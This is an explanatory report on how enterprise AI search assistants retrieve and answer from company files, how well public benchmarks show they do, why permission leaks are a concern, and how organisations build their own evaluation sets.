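# The Reliability of Enterprise AI Search and Knowledge Tools: Testing Answers and Permissions

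## How an enterprise assistant answers a question

An enterprise assistant is an AI tool that answers workers' questions from their organisation's own documents, messages and records. A worker types a question in ordinary language and, usually within seconds, gets a written answer with links to the files behind it. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. A traditional search engine returns a list of files for the worker to read, whereas an assistant also reads the files, so a worker who trusts the answer may never open the source and can miss a mistake. This ability also makes confidential information easier to find, because an answer can include details from a salary file that nobody would otherwise have come across. An organisation that buys an assistant therefore has to check that its answers are correct and that it shows each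 worker only the information they are allowed to see.

These tools are now widely used. On its earnings call of 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, about twice the 15 million that Foley (2026) recorded in January in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. A seat is a licence and may go unused, but *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates from chat logs that 82% to 89% of Copilot's chat use is for work. In a Gallup survey that Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 47% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI tools, and 49% of those who use AI at work use it for search or research. The survey covers all AI tools, including those without access to company files.

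### From the file to the answer

Suppose a worker asks, "How many days may I work from abroad?" The company's current policy, in force since January 2026, allows 30 working days a year and requires a manager's approval for any stay longer than ten days in a row. An older policy, which nobody deleted, allowed 20 days. The personnel department also keeps a confidential draft that would cut the limit to 15. The assistant has to answer from the current policy, ignore the old one and avoid revealing the draft.

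Most enterprise assistants answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and a language model then writes an answer from the results. Much of the work happens before a user asks a question.

An enterprise assistant's answer starts with connectors, which let the assistant read other systems. A synced connector copies content into the assistant's own store ahead of time, while a federated connector leaves the content in place and queries the other system live. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* lists more than 100 ready-made connectors for Copilot, including ones for Google Drive, Salesforce and Jira. With each item it copies, a synced connector also stores an access control list, which records the people and groups who may open the document. Microsoft's white paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* describes a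 "stale permissions window", the time between a change of access at the source and the next sync. The copied text can be out of date in the same way. If the personnel department changes a limit on Monday, the assistant may quote the old figure until the next sync.

The software then cuts each document into passages, which it stores and retrieves separately. A long handbook covers too many subjects for one score to describe it, and a model needs less computation to read short extracts. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistants on the files of a simulated company, uses segments of 512 tokens to analyse its collection. A token is a word or part of a word, so such a segment holds somewhat under 400 English words. Cutting a document can separate rules that belong together. If the 30-day limit is at the end of one passage and the approval rule is at the start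 of the next, a search may return only the limit.

The system then indexes the passages, usually in two ways. It builds a table that lists the passages containing each word, and it uses an embedding model to compute a list of numbers for each passage, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model that Sun and colleagues chose produces 3,072 numbers per text.

Keyword search uses the word table. Its usual formula, BM25, scores a passage by adding up a value for each word it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length stops long passages from scoring higher just because they contain more words. In the worker's question, "abroad" adds most to the score because "days" and "work" are common in a company's files. If the policy is titled "Temporary cross-border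 remote working" and never uses the word "abroad", keyword search can miss it.

Vector search is better suited to that case. The software uses the same embedding model to turn the question into a list of numbers, then ranks passages by how close their lists are to it. Closeness is commonly measured by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as directions in space. A value near 1 means nearly the same direction. "Cross-border remote working" lands close to "work from abroad". Vector search has more difficulty with internal jargon. Keyword search did better overall than vector search on the simulated company, and Sun and colleagues suggest as one cause that embedding models learn from public text, which rarely includes a firm's codenames, acronyms and ticket formats.

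Many systems run both searches and merge the results. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026) describes DocuSearch, a system for telecom engineers that merges them by reciprocal rank fusion. This method scores each passage by adding 1/(k + r) for every list in which it appears, where r is its rank in that list and k is a constant, commonly 60. The sum gives a lot of weight to agreement between the two searches. With k = 60, a passage ranked 60th in both lists scores 2/120, or about 0.0167, which is slightly more than the 1/61, or about 0.0164, scored by a passage that ranks first in one list and is absent from the other.

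None of these scores depends on who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, build their argument on this gap between relevance and authorisation, and they write the missing requirement as a rule with two parts. A system may return document d to user u for question q only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. The confidential draft on working abroad passes the relevance test easily, so only the permission test keeps it from a worker outside the personnel department. In Copilot, according to Microsoft, data access always follows the signed-in user's permissions. Products differ on whether they apply the test before or after the search picks its top results. The test also takes the recorded permissions at face value: if somebody has shared the draft's folder with the whole company by mistake, a case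 of oversharing, the draft passes.

The surviving passages, often about ten, go into a single prompt with the question and some standing instructions. Microsoft uses the term "grounding" for connecting a response to real information in this way, and explains it for ordinary users in *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. The language model then writes the reply from those passages and from whatever it absorbed in training, and the finished text doesn't show which parts came from which. A model trained on thousands of other employers' policies can produce a plausible limit without using this employer's policy.

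Citations are supposed to expose that. The system described in *MM-BizRAG* (2026) instructs its model to place document IDs after the statements they support, cite a document only if the answer used it, and never cite one outside the supplied sources. The model may not follow these instructions. A simple program can confirm that a cited document was among those supplied, but a reader or another model has to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. DocuSearch adds model checks on each passage, which make it slower. Over 200 queries, its answers took 12.6 seconds on average, including 8.4 for the checks and less than one for the search. Without the groundedness check, the share of grounded answers fell by 15.3 percentage points, the largest loss from removing any single component.

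### Agents that search in several steps

In the design above, software searches once and the model then writes one answer. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step. Arceo and Narsing describe a run in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool such as a search and receives the result, until a step with no tool call ends the run. An agent asked about working from abroad might open the policy, find a reference to a separate handbook on approvals, and search for the handbook before answering. A single search would have had to find both documents from the worker's original wording.

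Sun and colleagues built an agent of this sort that used command-line tools to list, search and open files. It decided how many documents to keep, whereas their keyword and vector searches always returned ten. When it found a relevant document, it could also look through the files stored nearby. The agent could take up to ten minutes per question, while a single search took a fraction of a second and writing the answer took a few seconds more.

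Each extra step can also introduce an error. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of tool-using agents on workplace questions, includes a question about who is responsible for a document-export feature. A version that searched only the documents found the owner, Priya, in the release plan. The full agent called its task-lookup tool and replied that no such task existed, although the task database listed it under her name. *Orbit AI* rightly treats this as a single observation that cannot establish a wider pattern, but it clearly shows that an agent can run a tool call and still give a wrong answer.

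### Five properties of a reliable answer

For the example company, a good reply would be "You may work from abroad for 30 working days a year. Any stay longer than ten days in a row needs your manager's approval," with a link to the 2026 policy. Testers call this reference answer the gold answer, and the document that contains it the gold document. Reliability depends on five properties, and a reply can fail on any one of them while the others look fine.

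| Property | Meaning | A reply that fails on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees with the gold answer and contradicts none of it | "20 working days a year, with approval for stays over ten days in a row," with a link to the old policy, which does set that limit |
| Complete | Contains all the separate facts in the gold answer | "30 working days a year," with nothing about approval |
| Supported by its source | The cited document bears out each statement | The full gold answer, with a link to the travel-expenses guide, which has no such rule |
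| Clear when the answer is missing | Tells the worker that the documents hold no answer | To a contractor, whom no policy covers: an accurate summary of the employees' rule, with no warning that it leaves contractors out |
| Permitted | Draws only on documents that the person asking may open | The gold answer plus "the limit may fall to 15 days," with a link to the confidential draft |

The distinctions in the table are less sharp in scoring. A marker who counts facts would also find the 20-day reply incomplete because it omits the figure 30. The only cause is still an outdated document. This error is hard to catch because the reply matches its source and passes a citation check, so only someone who knows the policy has changed will notice it.

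An assistant can give an answer that the documents don't support, or it can deny that something exists when it does. In *Orbit AI*, a model gave 16 November 2026 as the release date of a mobile app, though the workspace's documents did not support that date for that app. The agent that said Priya's task did not exist made the opposite mistake, which can harm the worker just as much, because someone who is told that no rule exists has no reason to keep looking.

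The right answer also depends on what the person asking is permitted to see. A personnel officer who asks about working from abroad may be allowed to know about the draft, while an engineer is not. If the only document on a subject is closed to the engineer, the assistant should reply that it found nothing, even though the company has an answer. A test with a single gold answer per question cannot account for this unless it also records who is asking.

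### Who produces the evidence

Benchmarks are published sets of questions with gold answers, which anyone can run. University researchers and vendors both write them. EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which has 500 questions over roughly 500,000 documents, comes mainly from staff of Onyx, an enterprise-search vendor. Company tests, whose results few outsiders see, use an organisation's own documents and questions from people who know those documents, such as policy owners and help-desk staff.

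Employers, public bodies, academics and vendors all run trials in which real staff use an assistant. *EvidenT* (2026) reports a one-month pilot in which 55 people in support, operations, compliance and product management submitted about 4,000 queries during their daily work. A pilot like this is good evidence of what workers ask, but showing that an assistant saves time requires a comparison with similar workers who lack it. Surveys are a weaker substitute for that comparison. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching, but this is their impression and was not measured.

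Vendors, security researchers, affected organisations and journalists publish incident reports after a leak or a harmful error. One report is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes the number of answers that caused no incident alongside it.

In much of this evidence, AI wrote the documents or questions, or graded the answers. EnterpriseRAG-Bench used AI at every stage. People helped to shape the outline of the simulated company, and a language model then wrote its files, the questions and the reference answers. In the published comparison of search methods, GPT-5.4 both wrote the answers and graded them. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company records, prints its prompt for generating questions and reference answers. The prompt tells a model to write as an employee might, for a reader with unrestricted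 access, so a high score on those questions does not show whether an agent respects permissions.

Researchers test assistants on invented files because no company will publish half a million of its real internal files. But invented files often look artificial. Sun and colleagues list timestamps such as 123456789, firms with variants of the name "ACME", and chat threads that rarely go off topic. When they gave a model only an overview of the company and asked it for 100 documents, an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's output) flagged more than 40 as very similar to another document. An AI judge can also have the same blind spots as the model it grades. These tests are useful for ranking methods on the same material, but much less useful for predicting how often an assistant will be right in a particular company.

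Vendors' interests need the same scrutiny, since a vendor picks the conditions of its own tests. Microsoft's white paper compares Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise on SharePoint files, as of 18 May 2026. None of the four products could read a file that the user had no access to. Copilot did better mostly where the testers had applied Microsoft's own controls, such as a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that blocks the use or sharing of certain content. They had configured that policy specifically to block processing by Copilot, and the other three products did not enforce it. Customers who rely on such policies need to know this, but the test judged rivals on a control built for Copilot, and the white paper goes on to recommend Copilot's own connectors.

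## What the public benchmarks measure and find

Companies do not publish their internal files, so public benchmarks use invented companies, disguised real ones, or documents that companies have already made public. On most of these benchmarks, systems get between a third and two thirds of the answers wrong. The most common reason is that search misses the right documents, but models also make mistakes when researchers give them exactly the documents they need.

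### Half a million files from an invented company

EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which Sun and colleagues released in May 2026, simulates a technology company named Redwood Inference. Its 511,962 documents imitate nine kinds of source. About 80% are Slack threads and Gmail messages, and the rest are project tickets, shared files, customer records, meeting transcripts, code reviews, support tickets and about 5,000 wiki pages.

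A language model wrote the files with two amounts of context. For the core of the collection, made up of projects of roughly 100 documents each, the model had the project plan and a list of the other documents, and it could open the ones it had already written. A meeting transcript can therefore refer to a decision recorded in a ticket. For the much larger remainder, the model had only a company overview, the main initiatives, formatting instructions and the names of neighbouring files. This was cheaper, but many of these documents mention employees who are not in the company's directory. All the questions that need several documents come from the core.

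Sun and colleagues then made the collection messier. They moved 5% of the documents to random folders within the same source and had a model move another 3% to wrong but plausible folders. The model also wrote near-duplicates with some facts changed, so that a chat thread might contradict an older customer record. A few folders hold memes, hackathon notes and other informal material.

Each of the 500 questions comes with a gold answer, a list of the separate facts in that answer and, for all but 30 questions, the gold documents. For the simplest questions, a model read one document and wrote a question about it. For the "semantic" questions, the model was told to avoid the document's own words. For the "not found" questions, an agent read a group of related documents and wrote a question that fell just outside what they covered.

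Sun and colleagues checked the gold documents by running three search systems on every question and having a panel of AI judges assess the results. They discarded any question whose gold documents needed correcting. This makes the scores cleaner, but it removes cases, common in real companies, where a second document answers the question equally well or better.

### Keyword search did best overall

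The baseline tests compared keyword search, vector search and an agent that used command-line tools to look through the folders. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each category.

| Category | Questions | What a correct answer needs | Keyword | Vector | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 175 | One document that shares some words with the question | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
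| Semantic | 125 | One document that uses different words from the question | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Reasoning within a document | 40 | Distant sections of one long document | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Project | 40 | Several documents from one project | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Constrained | 30 | The only one of many similar documents that meets every condition | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Conflicting information | 20 | The current fact, where documents disagree | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
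| Completeness | 20 | Every relevant document | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | An informal file in an unlikely place | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| High level | 10 | A general picture drawn from many documents | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Not found | 20 | Recognition that no document has the answer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 500 | | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

Keyword search also had the best document recall, at 68.4%, compared with 55.8% for the agent and 46.0% for vector search. The agent gave the most complete answers, covering 61.1% of the separate facts, compared with 56.0% for keyword search and 42.9% for vector search. It also returned an average of only two irrelevant documents per question, compared with about nine for the other two methods.

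The results on semantic questions are the most worrying for an employer, because workers often don't know the official name of what they are looking for. No method got half of these questions right. Vector search came last, finding only 24.8% of the gold documents, although it should have an advantage on these questions.

Scores in the small categories need more caution. In a category with 20 questions, each one is worth five points, so the gap between 90% and 80% on conflicting information is two answers. The perfect score on missing answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that made up an answer to one unanswerable question in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

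### Scores fall as the collection grows

Sun and colleagues also measured recall on samples of 5,000 to 160,000 documents and on the full collection. Recall fell with each increase in size for both keyword and vector search, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in more detail in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. They built 28 versions of the collection, from 1,144 documents up to the full set. Every version kept the gold documents and the most misleading near-matches, so any drop in the score comes from the added background documents. One open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote all the answers. The score is the benchmark's combined measure, which gives credit for completeness only when the answer is correct.

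| Documents | Keyword | Vector | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

The agent started slightly ahead of keyword search and ended 20 points behind it. Its text-search tool returned up to 30 matching files in no order of relevance, which is manageable in a small folder and nearly useless in a huge one. At full size, the agent reached its limit of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions. Wang and colleagues checked where it went wrong on a sample of 150 questions. At full size, it found at least one gold document for only 39.0% of them, against 71.6% for keyword search. When it did find one, it scored 85.9, against 73.8 for keyword search.

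They then replaced the agent's file tools with a ranked keyword search. On the same 150 questions, its score on the full collection rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for keyword search alone, and it used about a ninth as much text. An agent's result therefore depends heavily on its search tool and its model. Sun and colleagues' agent, which had GPT-5.4 and a wider range of commands, answered 60.6% of the questions correctly on the full collection, but that figure measures correctness alone, not the combined score.

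A company that pilots an assistant on a few thousand files will probably overestimate how well it will work on a larger collection. Even keyword search, the most stable of the three methods, scored 24 points lower on the largest collection than on the smallest.

### Keyword search against vector search elsewhere

Keyword search does not lead on every collection. In *EKRAG*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested assistants on material that NVIDIA, their employer, had published, mainly news releases and technical blogs. Fourteen people with backgrounds in business and finance wrote the questions. Yu and colleagues report 1,347 questions in their introduction, 1,348 in their data description and 3,200 in their conclusion.

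Keyword search had a recall of 7.4% within the top ten passages. The best embedding model reached 83.9%, and merging keyword results with vector results brought no real improvement. The documents may partly explain the reversal, since they come from a company's blog, the kind of public text that embedding models learn from. The set-up of the keyword search may also have contributed, because 7.4% is so low.

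EKRAG also shows why public documents are a poor substitute for private ones. Without any passages, a small model still scored 0.63 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.945 with five passages. Models can learn about NVIDIA's products in training, but they can't learn the contents of company files that were never online.

*EntLore* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, August 2026) is a better test of this point because it uses a real company's internal documents. Zheng, Wu and Liu changed the names, shifted the dates and translated the text from Chinese, which left 2,341 documents they could publish. Without the documents, eight models averaged 0.6% on questions about a fact in a single document.

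They also produced the gold answers in an unusual way. They built a private map of the company's people, projects, software modules and customers from its documents and official records, and people checked it. A program then computed each answer from the map, and a language model only worded the question, without seeing the answer. The model's mistakes therefore can't end up in the gold answer, as they can when a language model writes both.

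On EntLore, keyword search beat vector search again. Averaged over the eight models, keyword search scored 62.4% on questions with the answer in one document, and vector search scored 46.1%. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the scores were 51.4% and 32.5%. When both methods had found all the gold documents, their scores were close, at 75.7% and 72.1%, so most of the gap came from retrieval. An agent that ran the same vector search repeatedly did little better than a single search on these questions, and worse on the hardest ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their agent improved only once it had a better way to search.

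### Whether search or reasoning is the limit

The cleanest way to separate the two is to give a model the right documents and see how many answers are still wrong. HERB, a Salesforce benchmark presented in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025), was an early test of this kind for company data. Experts first wrote 41 question templates and worked out the steps needed to answer each. A language model then simulated the work of a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. For example, a product manager circulates a plan, and colleagues comment on it in chat and in a meeting. The simulation produced 39,190 items, of which 33,632 are chat messages.

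One question is which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product. The system has to collect bug reports from chats and meeting transcripts, remove the bugs that a code change has fixed, and count the rest for each customer. A single search rarely finds all of this information.

Scores were low. With GPT-4o, a combination of keyword and vector search averaged 20.6 out of 100, and an agent averaged 33.0, the best result on the full collection. Choubey and colleagues then narrowed the material to one product and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 41.9 when it searched that material as an agent, 76.6 when it had all of it in the prompt, and 85.8 when it had only the exact evidence for each question. They concluded that search was the main bottleneck, and the results for that model support this.

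Models still failed on some questions when given the evidence. Choubey and colleagues read 50 of the answers on which Gemini had scored zero. In 32, the reasoning was wrong. A typical mistake was to assume that people discussing an earlier release had also worked on it. In another 16, the model had used only part of the evidence, for example by counting reopened bugs but not those that had never been fixed.

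EntLore includes harder questions whose answers are not stated in any document. One report might mention that an engineer worked on a module, while other files place that module within a project. No file says the engineer was a member of the project, though anyone in the company would know it. Keyword search got 34.0% of these 234 questions right. The best method, GraphRAG, got 36.2%. It has a model build a network of people, projects and other entities before anyone asks a question. Even when given the documents needed to answer, models got 30.4% of these questions wrong, compared with 12.6% of questions about facts in one document and 6.2% of questions about facts spread over several. Zheng and colleagues treat the 30.4% as an upper limit on reasoning failures, since a model can also misread a file or run out of its allotted steps.

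Newer models do better on multi-document questions. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models on 80 such questions from EnterpriseRAG-Bench. The test used only 2,819 of the benchmark's documents, so the scores are not comparable with those for the full collection. An agent with GPT-5.5 got 62.1% correct when it searched the files itself and 87.1% when given the gold documents.

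They also tested a way to close that gap, called CorpusMap. Before any question is asked, software creates a page for each person, project or product that appears in at least two documents, with the main facts and links to every document that mentions it. With these pages, GPT-5.5 rose to 73.8% and read less than half as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the newer models on this test, reached 80.8%, about the same as its 80.4% with the gold documents. On a small collection, good organisation and a strong model can therefore remove nearly all of the loss from search.

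The next table sets the results side by side. The search is keyword search for EntLore and an agent for the other tests.

| Questions | Model | With search | With the right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntLore, fact in one document | Average of eight | 62.4 | 87.4 |
| EntLore, facts in several documents | Average of eight | 51.4 | 93.8 |
| EntLore, relation that no document states | Average of eight | 34.0 | 69.6 |
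| EnterpriseRAG-Bench, several documents | GPT-5.5 | 62.1 | 87.1 |
| HERB, all answerable questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 85.8 |
| HERB, questions about content | GPT-5.5 | 62.3 | 66.9 |

Search accounts for most of the loss in the first, second, fourth and fifth rows. In the last row, which covers HERB's content questions, such as which features a team discussed but never built, GPT-5.5 did almost as well with search as with the evidence supplied, but still lost a third of the score. Agents in 2025 scored between 25 and 36 on these questions, though with a different grader and version of the collection. As search improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from reasoning.

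*EGI-BENCH*, a 2026 suite that combines HERB with seven other tests of workplace agents, also covers newer models. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 66.6, and GPT-4o mini the lowest, 39.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on retrieval. The overall score combines skills as different as planning and software engineering, so it is a poor guide to how much easier HERB itself has become.

For *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG*, Narita, Peng and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) wrote 100 questions about 34 real documents, including financial reports, product specifications and regulations. They labelled each question for four kinds of difficulty: reasoning, retrieval, the layout of the source and how precisely the answer must point to its evidence. One question asks how aviation and satellite communications differ. The page with the answer is easy to find but hard to read, because the answer is in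 a small part of a chart.

Of the 100 questions, a basic system answered 9% correctly and an agent 17%. The agent improved from 0% to 12% on the questions that were hardest to search for, but only from 2.5% to 5% on those that needed the most reasoning. Narita and colleagues named reasoning as the greatest remaining constraint, but the evidence for this is weak. The step from 2.5% to 5% is only one or two more correct answers. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and did not test it with the correct pages supplied. Their question labels are more useful than their ranking of the causes, because the labels let readers see which kinds of question a system fails on.

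### Missing answers and conflicting documents

The perfect scores for recognising a missing answer on EnterpriseRAG-Bench differ sharply from other results. Wang and colleagues explain that these scores mainly reflect how readily a model declines to answer. A system that searches once and finds nothing useful tends to decline, while an agent that keeps searching may eventually give an answer that the files do not support.

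HERB has a much larger sample of 699 unanswerable questions. The GPT-4o agent recognised 23.0% of them, an agent with o4-mini 6.0% and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash 63.7%. GPT-4o with no access to the files did best, at 88.7%, because it had nothing from which to build a wrong answer, but it averaged only 4.6 on the answerable questions. A score for declining to answer therefore means little without the score on answerable questions.

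*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from China Mobile, has no connection with Onyx despite its similar name. It began with 491 questions that users had put to working systems, and gave 13 models a fixed set of documents for each question, so it tests the model without the search. In 227 cases the documents were on the right subject but did not contain enough to answer the question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in 42.7% of these cases, and the worst in 6.6%. Such documents seem to be more dangerous than plainly irrelevant ones.

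In another 309 cases the documents contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the conflict 44.3% of the time, the best result, and GPT-4.1 did so 18.5% of the time. On EnterpriseRAG-Bench, keyword search with GPT-5.4 got 90% of the conflict questions right. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks. Sun and colleagues wanted the up-to-date fact, while Miao and colleagues wanted the model to report the disagreement. An assistant can give the current limit for working abroad without mentioning that an older policy set a different one, and a worker who later finds the older policy may not know which to believe.

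All 13 models recognised conflicts more often when the prompt included explicit rules for handling them. Similar rules for missing information made a significant difference to only two models. Miao and colleagues did not assign the rules at random, so the questions with rules may also differ in other ways.

### How far an invented company resembles a real one

Sun and colleagues compared their invented company's files with a sample from their own company, Onyx, and with BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of web pages. For 1,000 documents from each collection, they measured the average cosine similarity to the ten nearest neighbours. The average was 0.83 for both the invented company and Onyx, and 0.69 for the web pages. By this measure, the right document is about as hard to distinguish from its neighbours in the invented company's files as in Onyx's.

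The match is weaker across topics. When Sun and colleagues divided each collection into ten topic groups, documents from different groups had an average similarity of 0.50 in the invented company and 0.36 at Onyx. Real companies accumulate more stray material, and language models are poor at inventing it. Sun and colleagues argue that the shortage hardly matters because search engines easily discard irrelevant files, which is plausible but untested. Onyx is also an AI software company, like the fictional one, so the comparison is weak evidence about a hospital or an insurer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one technology firm will suit some organisations better than others. HERB's imaginary company also makes software.

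The AI-written chat threads rarely go off topic and are longer than real ones, many of which are a single message. Their focus could make search easier, because each thread has a clear subject, or harder, because fewer threads are obviously irrelevant. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The files are plain text, without the tables, images and quoted replies common in real documents and emails, so the benchmark doesn't test how well tools read complex pages, a problem Narita and colleagues emphasise.

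The questions also draw disproportionately on the tidier sources. Wiki pages and support tickets together make up about 2% of the collection, yet each is a source for more than a fifth of the questions that have gold documents. An assistant that does well on this benchmark has been tested relatively little on chat threads, which are more than half of the files and probably the worst organised part of a real company's records.

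Disguising real documents can change how search methods rank. Zheng and colleagues ran 176 matched questions on both the company's original files and the public version. Systems given the gold documents scored highest on both, but the order of the ordinary search methods changed, and the score for keyword search differed by 28 points between the two versions. Translation and renaming alter the exact words that keyword search depends on. Zheng and colleagues therefore consider EntLore reliable for comparing broad groups of systems but unproven for ranking systems that score similarly.

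### The leaderboard and the missing test of permissions

Sun and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for EnterpriseRAG-Bench on Onyx's website. In June 2026, Onyx's product with GPT-5.4 ranked first with a score of 72.4, and OpenClaw was second with 68.2. OpenAI File Search scored 61.0, Azure AI Search 48.4, Google's Vertex AI Search 41.9 and LangChain 25.0. On the same page, Onyx invites visitors to contact it about running its product on their own files.

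Onyx's staff designed the test company, the questions and the scoring, so its first place is weak evidence that its product is better than its rivals. But Onyx publishes the files and code, so outsiders can check the results, and it offers to run other vendors' systems itself before listing them. The baseline comparison is more trustworthy than the leaderboard, because Onyx has less to gain from keyword search beating vector search, and Wang and colleagues independently found the same order. Onyx also ran an earlier test of 99 questions, *Benchmarking agentic RAG on workplace questions*, in which AI judges preferred its answers to those of ChatGPT Enterprise by 64% to 36% and to those of Claude Enterprise by 68% to 32%.

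None of the ten categories tests permissions. The questions come from no particular user, each has one gold answer, and the baseline systems could read the whole collection. HERB, EKRAG, EntLore and the Fujitsu benchmark have no questions about permissions either. An assistant that showed every employee the confidential draft on working abroad could score as well as one that kept it private, or better, because it could draw on more documents. Some improvements to search may also increase the risk of leaks. Jeong and colleagues warn that their pages on people and projects could combine sensitive details from scattered files, or expose files to people who have no right to open them. They suggest building a separate set of pages for each level of access.

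## Building a test from a company's own questions

No public benchmark contains a particular company's files or its workers' questions, so a company needs its own test to find out how often an assistant will answer correctly. Organisations that have published accounts of building such a test since 2025 used between 50 and about 500 questions. The company first collects and sorts real questions, then writes gold answers, each with a date, and finally adds questions that its files cannot answer.

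### Collecting real questions

Most companies already hold some of their workers' questions in search logs, help-desk tickets or pilot records. In *EvidenT*, Bloomberg researchers took about 500 test questions from the roughly 4,000 that staff had asked during a pilot. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox did something similar for its search assistant, Dash, by collecting its own employees' questions, anonymising them and ranking the top ones. A random sample of everything workers typed keeps common and rare questions in their true proportions, while a list of top questions leaves out the many that come up only once.

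Help-desk tickets need more cleaning. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) built a test from the tickets of Purdue University's research computing centre. They left out 19,714 tickets from an older system, many of which concerned retired hardware, and started with 15,268 newer ones. Software first masked names and e-mail addresses, and a language model then extracted the question and the solution from each conversation. A second round of masking caught another 4,557 personal details, mostly usernames. After more filtering, 400 questions became the test. Tickets probably over-represent hard questions, since people who find the answer themselves don't file one.

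A company with no logs can ask people for questions. Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) describes a workshop in which a customer's experts wrote down what they often need to know and what is hard to find, then colour-coded each question by the system that holds the answer. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, surveyed students at Warsaw University of Technology before the launch of a faculty chatbot and got 322 questions from 89 people. They recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before any launch. They warn that people put less effort into a survey than into a conversation with an assistant, so logged questions should replace surveyed ones as soon as they are available.

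Cleaning can also remove too much. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used real questions that staff at the software company Pegasystems had asked two internal assistants. The final sets had 94 and 99 questions, and for at least one of the two, an expert had kept only the relevant and sensible questions. Workers will still ask vague and misdirected questions after the launch, so a company should at least record how many questions it removed and why.

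### Sorting questions by type and by harm

An average score can hide a serious weakness, so each question needs labels. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a test at the French telecoms company Orange, where employees wrote 96 questions about 479 business documents and labelled each one by form. There were 19 yes-or-no questions, 22 asking who, what, where or when, 14 asking why, and 17 for each of how, how many, and what happens under some condition.

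Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions from the company database of Thumbtack, an online marketplace. They used ten questions in each of five business areas. They recommend labelling questions by business area, type, ambiguity and the risk of the decision that depends on the answer, so that loose questions about trends are scored separately from finance questions that need exact figures.

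To judge harm, the tester can ask the document's owner what would happen if a worker acted on a wrong answer, and whether anyone would notice in time. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe applies the second question to errors. The most severe errors are answers that look right but are wrong, and Adobe's teams aim to keep these below 5%. A wrong limit for working abroad belongs in that class, because a worker who is told "20 days" has no reason to doubt it. A wrong opening time for the canteen does little damage, and the worker discovers the error on arrival.

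### Writing and dating the gold answers

At Thumbtack, the expert responsible for each business area drafted its gold answers, and a second analyst approved them. Each was marked to show whether it was still a draft. Besides the right figure, a gold answer can name the sources a response must use or avoid, the period it should cover and the claims it must not make. Preparing gold answers takes a lot of experts' time, and only the ten finance questions had complete ones when Kolli and colleagues ran their tests.

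For the question about working abroad, the record might contain the limit and the approval rule as separate facts, the 2026 policy as the source, the older policy as a source to avoid, and the name of the policy's owner. Bloomberg's experts listed documents that were sufficient to answer each question but did not try to list every valid one, so the scoring did not penalise an answer for citing a different document.

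Reusing existing answers as gold answers saves work but can cause problems. At Pegasystems, an expert edited the assistant's own answers, which is quick, but the gold answers may keep the assistant's wording and emphasis and so favour it in later comparisons. Many staff replies from Purdue's help desk reported something the engineer had done, such as "I've added you to the standby queue", which an assistant can't do. A language model rewrote these replies as instructions for the user, and Barezi and colleagues removed another 632 that still claimed an action or described a temporary state. Their test therefore uses real questions with gold answers partly written by AI.

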